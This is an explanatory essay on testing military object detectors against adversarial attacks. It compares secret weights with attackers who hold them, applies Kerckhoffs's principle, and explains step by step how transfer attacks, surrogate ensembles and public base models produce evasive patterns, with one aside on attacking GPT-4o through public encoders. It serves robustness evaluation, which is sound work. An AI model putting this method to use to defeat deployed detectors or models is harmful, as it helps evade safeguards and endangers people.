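# Captured platforms, secret model weights and transfer attacks on military AI

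## What a robustness test assumes about the attacker

Drones, munitions and military vehicles now carry neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, often the task of finding objects in camera images. An opponent may be able to make such a network miss a vehicle by painting a calculated pattern on the vehicle's roof. So an army has good reason to include deliberate deception in its acceptance test, the test a buyer uses to decide whether a delivered system meets its requirements. Any such test has to assume something about what the deceiver knows. The buyer can assume that the numbers inside the network will stay secret, or that the enemy will eventually read them out of a captured platform.

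A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Its camera can feed a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each vehicle in the frame and labels it, for example as "tank" or "truck".

### The detector, its weights and the gradient

In *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write a model as a function h_θ(x). For the munition, x is a camera frame and θ is the weights, the numbers (usually millions) that the network learns in training. The architecture is the layout of the calculation that uses those numbers. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's output and the correct labels. After that the weights stay fixed, and together with the architecture they determine how the detector behaves, so two munitions with the same weights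 have the same blind spots.

Training relies on the gradient. A loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the output is for frame x when the true label is y, and the gradient tells the computer how J changes when it nudges each weight a little. An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round, holding the weights fixed and asking how J changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One of the simplest attacks is then a single line:

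x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The formula moves every pixel by a small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Papernot and colleagues report that a model that was close to the best of its time at recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images produced this way. The formula uses the model's weights, θ, so an attacker without them cannot compute the gradient directly and has to estimate it or use one from another model.

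An evasion attack changes an input or a physical object to make a trained model err when it is in use. Nobody on a battlefield can edit the pixels inside the munition's camera, so the attacker has to change the vehicle, for instance by adding an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to mislead a vision model. The pattern must work at different distances and viewing angles and in different weather. This is harder than editing pixels, but it can work. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which printouts of manipulated images fooled an object-recognition model that received only photographs of the printouts.

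### What the attacker can get at

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This section concerns knowledge, which is usually divided into three levels.

- White-box access: the attacker has the architecture and the weights. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, adds the list of categories the model uses, and notes that the attacker can then prepare and check an attack offline, where the defender will hardly notice. Enemy engineers could run a copy of the detector in a workshop and repaint a truck until the box around it disappears.
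- Grey-box access: the attacker has part of the knowledge, such as the architecture, the training data or the public base model. The enemy might know, say, that the contractor started from a popular public detector and trained it further on secret imagery.
- Black-box access: the attacker has neither architecture nor weights, and can at most observe the model's outputs.

Usage varies (Papernot and colleagues count even partial knowledge as white-box), but "black-box" is the bigger problem because it covers two very different positions. An attacker with query access can feed chosen inputs to the target model, observe the outputs, and adjust the attack. An attacker without query access builds or downloads a surrogate model to stand in for the target, computes the attack on it, and hopes that the attack also works on the target. This is called a transfer attack. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First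 AI*, puts both positions under one heading. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep them apart. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) does too, and its transfer attacker makes zero queries to the target while preparing the attack.

For the munition the distinction is decisive. A commercial image-recognition service gives query access to anyone with an account. A munition in flight gives practically none: the enemy sees where it dives, once, and had no control over the frames that led it there. (An intact captured munition might restore query access even if its memory stayed unreadable.)

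### One model, several robust accuracies

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still handles correctly under a stated attack. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP) instead, which combines correct location with correct label. It is easy to report either score without specifying the attack, but the score is then meaningless as a measure of robustness.

R_bb is the lowest robust accuracy a tester finds using transfer attacks, without the model's weights or any queries to it, and R_wb is the lowest a tester finds using the weights. Someone who holds the weights can still use any transfer attack, so for the same permitted size of change, the true R_wb cannot be higher than the true R_bb. If a test report shows a higher R_wb than R_bb, the tester ran the white-box attack badly.

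How far apart can the two be? Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, trained image classifiers specifically to resist transfer attacks from publicly available models. They combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms to get 264 attacks, and scored each classifier against whichever attack hurt it most. They also measured what happened when the attacker could do more. These are the results for one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes:

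| What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% |
| Public surrogates only, worst of 264 attacks (R_bb) | 88.6% |
| 100 queries to the model | 55.2% |
| 1,000 queries to the model | 8.8% |
| The weights (R_wb) | 0% |

A vendor could truthfully describe this classifier as 88.6% robust or as 0% robust. The example is extreme because the classifier was trained only against transfer attacks, and the attacks were digital changes to small images, which are very different from paint on a truck. It still shows that R_bb alone does not guarantee any minimum R_wb.

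R_bb also depends on the attacks the tester thought to try, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates (models without any training against attacks), could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. A hostile army also fits the description of the dedicated and well-financed attacker who, Sitawarin and colleagues concede, could probably train a private surrogate and so get around their defence.

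### The case for relying on secrecy

Applied to the munition, the secrecy argument is that the armed forces classify the weights and the enemy cannot query the detector, so the only real attacker is one with a surrogate and no feedback. On this argument, R_bb is the right measure of the danger, because a white-box test assumes an attacker who does not exist.

Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box threat model "unrealistic" and complain that most past literature assumes it anyway. Fenaux and colleagues say the same of most real-world systems, because developers guard their parameters closely, and add that query rate limits largely deal with attackers who probe the model. They also find that hiding only whether a model has defences can help, because attacks work better when the surrogate matches the target in this respect, and an attacker who has to guess may guess wrong. On CIFAR-10,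 attacks from undefended surrogates reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.20 points more than attacks from the best defended surrogate did. A wrong guess mattered much less against defended targets, where even the weakest defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, but by only 4.61 points.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks meant to hide objects from US Department of Defense systems. It finds many of them infeasible in operation because they require too much knowledge and rely on impractical ways of reaching the target. Cheaper methods that involve no machine learning often work better. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, according to the key findings from RAND, the research organisation that published the study. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity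 and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes much academic work on adversarial AI as remote from operations and liable to fail in real situations.

The standard way to raise R_wb is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs. This makes the model less accurate when it isn't under attack, which should worry a buyer more than any other part of the argument. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Sitawarin and colleagues list 80.4% accuracy without an attack for an undefended model, 78.6% for their own and 63.0% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. A vehicle detector that lost a similar amount of accuracy would miss or mislabel more vehicles on every flight, to protect against an attack that might never come.

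While a model's weights remain secret, that secrecy can protect it if it was trained against transfer attacks, but not if it has no defence. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) makes the common argument that keeping parameters and query access private is not an effective protection, because attacks transfer. The results in *PubDef* support this for undefended models. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.0% under the worst transfer attack, even though its weights were secret. For the classifier trained against transfer attacks, keeping the weights secret raised accuracy under attack by 88.6 points.

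A more serious problem is that the argument for limiting the rate of queries applies to a model on its owner's server, and a munition is not on that server. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that their defence suits only models whose weights can stay secret, and that attackers can reverse-engineer a model once its owner deploys it to users. Papernot and colleagues made the same point in 2016 about models on smartphones. The RAND finding has a similar weakness, because high knowledge requirements protect a system only while the enemy lacks that knowledge.

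### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the enemy who knows the system

Cryptographers had this dispute long before neural networks. In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

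When Kerckhoffs said that part of a cipher system should need no secrecy, he meant the material equipment, namely tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices. He argued that if too many people carry such a secret, any engagement involving one of them can compromise it, even if none of them is a traitor. He wanted the French army to give up its code dictionary for that reason alone. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

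Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version of the principle, that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys and everything else should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built the same assumption into his mathematics in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where the enemy "knows the system being used". He answered the objection that this is unrealistic by calling the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

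Machine-learning researchers borrowed the principle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) assumes by default that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for white-box testing. The first is that it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. The second is that a defence that relies on obscurity could fail entirely once that obscurity is lost.

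### A key is cheap to change and a model is not

The borrowing from cryptography is imperfect, though. A cryptographic key is a short string that its owner can replace if the enemy gets it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender to keep a secret only if it is small, easy to replace and impossible to extract. The munition's secret is the detector itself, which has millions of weights. Replacing it means training a new model, testing it and loading it onto every munition in the stockpile.

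Some researchers have tried to protect classifiers with a secret key that is separate from the model's weights. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a classifier in which everything is public except a key used in one processing step, though it notes that keeping the key secret may not be trivial. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to scramble each image before the model receives it. But the model has to learn to read images scrambled with that key, so changing the key means retraining the model, which is most of the work that a replaceable key was meant to save.

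Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy would have the system but not the key, so a tester must decide which of the two the weights are. They look like his code dictionary, which was bulky, identical in every unit and present at every engagement. On that reading, the tester should assume that the enemy has them. A defender of secrecy can answer that the weights are the key, and a key may be secret. But then Kerckhoffs's third requirement applies, that users can change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, say people often forget this requirement. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through a long campaign. Shannon's framework also gives a reason not to rely on secret weights, because a system with only one possible key has no secrecy. Munitions that share the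 same weights are in that position once the enemy has read the weights from one of them.

The analogy with cryptography also fails in a way that favours secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle is easy to follow in cryptography because good ciphers stay safe even when everything but the key is public. Nobody has a detector like that, and in 2023 Sitawarin and colleagues saw no clear path to strong robustness in any deployable model. A buyer who applied the principle strictly might have to reject every detector on offer, including ones that would be useful for years before an enemy learned to fool them.

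Kerckhoffs's opponents made a comparable argument that orders in war matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that resists for that long is good enough. He replied that some messages matter for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. The two sides disagreed about how long secrecy had to last and what followed when it ended, but neither disputed that it had some value.

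The same can be put in a formula. Let q be the probability that the enemy holds the weights at the moment of an attack. The robust accuracy to expect is then

R = (1 − q) · R_bb + q · R_wb

With the *PubDef* figures, the average is about 80% for q = 0.1 and about 44% for q = 0.5. This average is a little misleading because the losses would not be spread evenly over time. The fleet would perform at R_bb until the enemy had the weights and a working white-box attack. It would then perform near R_wb during the exposure window, which lasts until the fleet's owner replaces the model.

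The secrecy argument therefore depends on two questions that cannot be answered with cryptography: how much secrecy lowers an attacker's success (the size of R_bb − R_wb for real detectors and physical attacks), and how long the secrecy lasts once the munitions are in use.

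## How an attack is built without access to the model

An enemy who has neither the munition's weights nor any way to query its detector can still build a model that does the same job, find a pattern that fools it, and paint that pattern on their trucks. Whether the pattern also fools the munition's detector depends on how similar the two models are, and the enemy can do a fair amount to increase that similarity.

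Attacks using surrogate models predate today's detectors. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues credit Biggio and co-workers with the first evasion attack of this kind. Papernot and others later tested two hypotheses in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016): that attacks transfer strongly between models, even those that use different learning techniques, and that this makes practical attacks possible against any unknown classifier. To test the second, they attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

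### From photographs to a painted truck

The attacker starts by collecting images that resemble the target model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them partly by how much data the attacker has and how far it overlaps with the target model's. Less overlap can weaken an attack considerably. The attacker cannot get the contractor's secret imagery, but the munition's detector is built to find the attacker's own vehicles, which the attacker can photograph from the air as often as they like.

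Next the attacker needs a surrogate model. They can train one on the collected images, or download a public detector and perhaps train it further. The attacker needs the surrogate's weights, written θ̂ here, to compute gradients, but its architecture does not have to match the target's.

The attacker then runs the one-line attack from the previous section on the surrogate, with θ̂ in place of the unknown θ:

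x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ̂, x, y))

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers usually take many smaller steps and recompute it each time:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ̂, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection. Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss.

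To design paint for a truck, the attacker changes only the pixels of the pattern and has to allow for distance, angle and light. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *AdvSerial* to design clothing that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road. They rendered the pattern on moving three-dimensional figures and adjusted it until the surrogate missed the figures in many consecutive frames.

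Finally, the attacker applies the pattern. For an army, this is the weakest point of the method, because nobody can test the pattern against the real detector beforehand. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given attack will transfer to an unseen model.

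### A worked example with four numbers

A toy classifier measures the brightness of four regions of a frame on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each measurement by a weight, and adds the results. If the total is positive, it reports a truck. The attacker has one such classifier as a surrogate, and the munition carries a slightly different one.

For a frame that does show a truck, let the loss be minus the score. The sign step then darkens each region where the surrogate's weight is positive and brightens each region where it is negative. With ε = 0.25:

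| Region | Brightness | Surrogate's weight | Target's weight | Brightness after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −1 | −2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −2 | 1 | 0.45 |

The surrogate's score falls from 1.2 to −0.8. The target's score falls from 1.3 to −0.2, so the munition misses the truck too, although the attacker never used its weights.

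The attack carries over because the two sets of weights have the same sign in three regions out of four. In region 4 the signs differ, so the extra brightness helps the munition. Overall, the target's score drops by 1.5. An attacker with the target's own weights could have lowered it by 2.0 with the same ε.

That difference can decide whether the attack works. With ε = 0.2, the surrogate's score is −0.4, so the attack appears to succeed in the workshop, but the target's score is still 0.1 and the munition detects the truck. An attacker with the target's weights would have lowered that score to −0.3.

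A change of 0.2 or 0.25 is very visible, but only because the example has four inputs. The effect on a linear score is up to ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so over hundreds of thousands of pixels a very small ε can be enough. (Repeating the step in smaller pieces would gain nothing here, since a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere.)

### Why two models make the same mistake

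Demontis and colleagues turn this into a general rule by treating the loss as roughly linear near the original image. If the attacker may move the image a total distance ε, the target's loss rises by about

ΔJ ≈ ε · S · cos φ

S is the length of the target's own gradient, and φ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker who has the weights has φ = 0 and gets the full ε · S. So cos φ is roughly the share of the white-box damage that remains when the attacker must use another model. In the toy example, cos φ is 12/18, or about 0.67. The attack there achieved 75% of the white-box effect instead of 67% because the example limited the change in each region rather than the total distance, which slightly changes the measure.

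The rule is an approximation, and it is more accurate for small changes or smooth models than for a large painted patch on a complicated network. It still separates what each side controls. The attacker can reduce φ by choosing a better surrogate but has no influence on S. The contractor can reduce S, for example by regularizing the model, which means penalizing large weights during training so that the output changes more gently with the input.

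Demontis and colleagues trained target classifiers on 5,900 handwritten eights and nines and trained surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets. The transfer attack came closer to matching the white-box attack when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's. Simpler, more heavily regularized surrogates generally worked better than complex ones. When they trained the surrogates on only a fifth of the data, the attacks still transferred with similar errors.

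Their explanation for the advantage of simple surrogates is that a complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on the particular images it trained on. An attack can settle on one of these bumps and stop. In another model the bump may not be there, even if that model is of the same kind and the training data came from the same source. They measure this as the variance of the loss at the attacked image across surrogates trained on different samples. It also explains how a transfer attack occasionally does more damage than a white-box attack, since a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution than the target's own bumpy loss. (As the previous section noted, that is a sign of a poor white-box attack.)

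Attacks transferred even to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to follow. One tree separated eights from nines by checking whether one pixel was above 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a second experiment, on Android malware, the main findings held, but the forests were much harder to fool because the attacker changed only a few features and most trees didn't use them. The models were small by current standards (the neural networks for digits had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each), so the advice to pick a simple surrogate may not apply to large detectors.

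According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and others suggested in 2019 that separately trained models have aligned gradients because of the data they learn from. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards any model for using these patterns, whatever its architecture, so models trained on similar data end up with similar weaknesses. If that is right, a contractor cannot prevent attacks from transferring just by designing an unusual network.

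### What makes an attack transfer better

An attacker who doesn't know the target can attack many surrogates at once and look for a pattern that fools all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, did this with up to 64 public image classifiers, and tried to make targets with different architectures report a specific wrong label, such as "ship". The success rate followed a simple curve, where n is the number of surrogates and a and c depend on the target and the setting:

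success rate ≈ a · log n + c

Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 32 to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. These gains have to shrink as the rate nears 100%. But public models are free, and the larger ensembles raised success by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 30% against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the image before classifying it. With a group of public image encoders as surrogates, the method succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model.

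However, averaging the gradients of many models does not work well. Liu and colleagues found that gradients from ordinary models often point in conflicting directions, so in a large ensemble they cancel out and the attack stalls. They instead look for directions on which the surrogates agree, because a direction that many models share is more likely to have a small φ with an unknown model.

Averaging over transformations works on a similar principle. At each step the attacker shifts, rotates, rescales or blurs the image in several random ways and follows the average gradient, so the pattern cannot depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. A physical pattern needs this robustness anyway, because the munition's camera will never see the truck from exactly the same angle as the attacker's photograph.

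In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared an attack of this type with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which they ran without such averaging. The mean success rate across all surrogates was 19.52% for the first attack and 7.21% for AutoAttack. The two also differ in other ways, so the averaging may not account for the whole gap.

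Their experiment mainly tested which similarities between surrogate and target matter. They trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from faked ones, using every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. A backbone is the main body of a network, which turns an image into a list of features, and pretraining is the general training it gets before anyone adapts it to a task. Under AutoAttack, sharing a backbone raised the success rate most, by 22.34 percentage points. Under the attack with transformations, shared pretraining added 21.25 points and shared training data added 19.03.

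These classifiers only give a yes-or-no answer about a face, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a painted truck would escape detection. The pattern matters more, because a contractor that starts from public parts shares some of these things with anyone else who downloads those parts.

### A public base model gives part of the secret away

Training a vision model from scratch takes many images and a lot of computing power, so developers often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. If the munition's contractor fine-tuned a public detector, the enemy can download the same detector and know the architecture of the shared part and the weights from which fine-tuning began. This is grey-box access, and keeping the finished weights classified does not prevent it.

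Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training it from scratch would, so the fine-tuned model's gradients are likely to stay closer to those of the base model. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reported that attacks transfer better between a model and its fine-tuned version than between two models trained independently. It also pointed out that a hostile party could publish a pretrained model to attack whatever others build on it. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) defines a version of the threat for vision transformers, a newer architecture, in which the attacker has full access to the public model but knows nothing about the fine-tuning.

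Arakelyan and colleagues tested how much the base model alone is worth. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public pretrained models and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets that shared a base. They also built an attack that uses no surrogate of the finished classifier at all. It takes the public backbone B and changes the image so as to increase

1 − cos( B(x), B(x′) )

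This measures how much the features of the altered image differ in direction from those of the original. The attacker does not need labels or knowledge of the target model's task. If the features no longer describe a truck, whatever the contractor built on them receives little useful information about the truck.

The attack came close to white-box results. In a separate test with one backbone, knowing only the backbone's weights was about as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their attack beat a strong black-box attack, but this comparison is less informative than the one with white-box access because they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image, and they say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

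Two of the results favour the contractor. Attacks through fine-tuned surrogates worked very well when the target's developer had retrained only the last layers, but much worse when the developer had retrained all the weights. They were also less effective on specialized datasets (pet breeds and flower species) than on general ones. A detector for military vehicles seen from above is specialized, and a contractor could reasonably retrain all of it. But the attack on the backbone itself worked well however the developer had tuned the target.

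More recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned public speech models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the fine-tuned models using only the public versions, without querying the fine-tuned ones. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The added noise was nearly imperceptible, and the attack still worked on models with up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning.

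A developer who expects this attack can train against it. Nafez and colleagues added examples computed on the public model to the fine-tuning data, along with two further measures, and reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%. They found this more effective against such attacks than ordinary adversarial training, which is meant to make the model resist every possible change.

But an attacker who knows the method can train their own surrogate the same way and attack that instead. Training against the public model alone gave limited protection against this attack. The developers had to add examples that also used the target's own gradients, which reduced protection against the simpler attack. *PubDef* has the same weakness against a private surrogate.

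Neither of the two larger studies used an object detector, and changing every pixel of an image or every instant of a recording is easier than painting a truck. The studies still undermine the claim that a fine-tuned model is a black box to an enemy who can guess its base model. Few public detectors are popular, and an attacker who is unsure which one was the base can include them all in the ensemble.

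### Where transfer fails

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The 2020 survey of attacks in cyber security reports a 2017 finding that attacks meant to cause any error transfer easily, while attacks aimed at a chosen label rarely produce that label on the new model. Different models stop labelling the altered image as a truck, but they give it different wrong labels. Liu and colleagues built their large ensembles to overcome this, and partly succeeded. An army that only wants its trucks overlooked therefore has an easier task than one that wants a munition to classify a truck as an ambulance.

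Differences in architecture can also matter. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks on deepfake classifiers were weaker when the surrogate had a different backbone from the target. Such differences are less of an obstacle in attacks on object detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that transferred successfully from YOLO models, a popular family of fast detectors, to Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN also worked against YOLO models.

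*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) used YOLOv8x to alter digital images, which then fooled Faster R-CNN 80.44% of the time, RetinaNet 84.37% and a detector based on the Swin transformer 73.61%. An older attack reached 16.23% in the same comparison.

The fivefold gap between an old attack and a new one suggests that the attack method matters at least as much as the detector's architecture. If a contractor tests a detector with one attack and it doesn't transfer from YOLO, the fault may lie in that attack, so it would be rash to count the detector's unusual architecture as a defence.

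An unusual sensor is probably a better obstacle. The black-box attacks that Demontis and colleagues analyse assume that the attacker knows what kind of input the model receives, which for a camera means pixels. If the munition uses a thermal camera or radar, a surrogate trained on colour photographs takes the wrong kind of input. A pattern of coloured inks may not appear in a thermal image, which depends on how much heat a surface gives off. The attacker would need images from a similar sensor and materials that change what it records. That makes the attack more expensive, especially if the munition compares several sensors, but an army that owns similar sensors could collect the images.

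### How published success rates mislead

Suya and colleagues show that published attack success rates can be too high or too low. These rates are the obvious first source for estimating R_bb, the robust accuracy under transfer attacks.

A success rate near 100% may show only that the test was easy. When an attack on an ordinary classifier can change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range and any error counts as success, almost every method succeeds nearly 100% of the time. Halving the permitted change reduced the success rate of some attacks to below 60%. Against an adversarially trained target, the success rates of the best and worst methods differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

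In the most heavily studied setting, the attacker has a surrogate model trained on data very similar to the target's. An army is more likely to have many images that overlap only partly with the contractor's. Suya and colleagues call this perhaps the most relevant practical case, but found hardly any research on it.

Other tests underestimate the attacker because they stop too early. Researchers often compare attacks after a fixed number of steps, typically 10, or 40 for attacks aimed at a chosen label. When Suya and colleagues let one attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished in less time than a rival attack needed for 40 steps. An enemy preparing a paint scheme has weeks, so a 40-step limit is unrealistic.

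It is hard for the attacker to know when to stop. Success against the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success against the target was still low and rising, as in the toy example at ε = 0.2, where the surrogate is already fooled and the target is not. But running the attack for longer can also lower success. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogate kept increasing. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot see that peak, but a researcher who tests on the target can, and may report the best value.

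Comparisons between attack methods can also be unfair. The developers of one published attack, which used both surrogates and queries, showed that it needed fewer queries than an older attack that had no surrogates. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same surrogates, it needed 117 queries on average, against 1,242 for the newer one. A claim that some method is the strongest known attack, and therefore a sufficient test, needs to be checked for this kind of unequal comparison.

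How a study combines its results can matter more than any of this. Mamede and colleagues got their averages of 7.21% and 19.52% by treating every surrogate as equally likely. At least one combination of surrogate and attack fooled the target in 64.48% of cases, when they left out surrogates that shared the target's backbone or had all of its training data.

This figure is an upper limit for the surrogates and attacks tested, because it uses the best combination for each image, chosen afterwards. An enemy who can apply only one coat of paint has to choose beforehand. The averages are too low, because a competent enemy would not pick a surrogate at random. A buyer has the delivered model and can test attacks from every surrogate against it, so the acceptance report can give both the upper limit and the result for the single most damaging attack.

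## How much the weights add to an attacker's success

The benefit of keeping a detector's weights secret is the difference R_bb − R_wb, the accuracy that an enemy can destroy only with the weights. Published measurements of this difference, or of something close to it, range from zero to almost 90 percentage points. Most of the spread comes from whether the model had a defence and how hard the attacker without the weights tried.

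### RAND's five attackers

In the RAND report that finds many of these attacks infeasible, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the single-step formula. They compared five attackers, of whom one had the weights and the other four had to train a surrogate. Those who didn't know the architecture guessed it wrongly.

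| What the attacker has | Points of accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model still did 85% as much damage as one who had the weights. Having the weights added 10 points for that attacker, but only 2 points for one who already had the data and the architecture. Data alone added 2 points, architecture alone added 3, and both together added 8. If a contractor fine-tunes a public detector on secret imagery, the enemy is roughly in the "architecture only" row, but also knows the starting weights, a case RAND did not test.

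Zhang and colleagues conclude that even 18% accuracy is low enough to disrupt operations. On these figures, secrecy protects very little, which does not fit well with their advice to guard model parameters and training data first. They concede in a note that knowing these details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this case, and they expect the advantage to vary.

The experiment was deliberately simple, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than 10 points. The classifier had no defence. The attack took a single step, so a better white-box attack could have removed up to 8 more points of accuracy, and a better transfer attack could have closed most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any surrogate trained on it resembles the target. Blurring the least informed attacker's training images left the target with 20% accuracy instead of 18%,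 but blurring is a mild change compared with the difference between a contractor's secret imagery and an enemy's own photographs of trucks. Their report also describes the target as having 64 hidden layers in one place and three layers in another, so it is hard to tell how far off the attacker's guess at the architecture was. The researchers recommend that the Department of Defense repeat the measurement on models it actually uses.

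### Patterns for tanks and frigates

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, attacked a model much closer to a munition's detector. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They then used the model's weights to compute a single faint pattern to lay over every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range.

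A pattern computed from infrared frames taken at 1,500 metres cut mean mAP at the seven other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference. Another pattern, computed from two vehicles, cut mAP on the remaining seven from 0.62 to 0.02.

The abstract gives a median loss above 95% for both tests. In the detailed results, the median is 97% for the vehicles but about 90% for the distances. Some of the individual losses are also small in absolute terms. At 4,500 metres the attack removed 100% of the detector's mAP, but the mAP was only 0.10 before the attack.

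Besides having the weights, the attacker must alter the video between the camera and the detector. An enemy who could do that to a munition in flight would have simpler ways to stop the munition. The experiment shows how low R_wb can go for a detector of military vehicles, but not how close an enemy could get to that value with paint.

Van Lier and colleagues did not set out to measure transfer, but one of their tests comes close. They trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of three kinds of video: visible light, mid-wave infrared (which records heat) by day, and the same infrared by night. They then tried each pattern on the other two kinds. Here are the mean reductions in mAP:

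| Pattern computed on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The white-box results are on the table's diagonal. In every other cell the pattern lost at least half its effect, even though the detectors shared an architecture, public starting weights and the same vehicles. However, moving a pattern to another detector seems to have changed the imagery too, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage came from having the weights and how much from attacking the right sensor. An enemy who knew that the munition used infrared at night would not prepare a pattern on daytime colour video.

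The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested patterns that a navy could plausibly paint on a ship. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) trained a network to draw patterns that would make a classifier mistake frigates for civilian ships. They added the patterns digitally, inside a marked area on each ship. Some of their classifiers were trained on 3,600 pictures of frigates and cruise ships, and others on 93,000 pictures of military and civilian ships in general.

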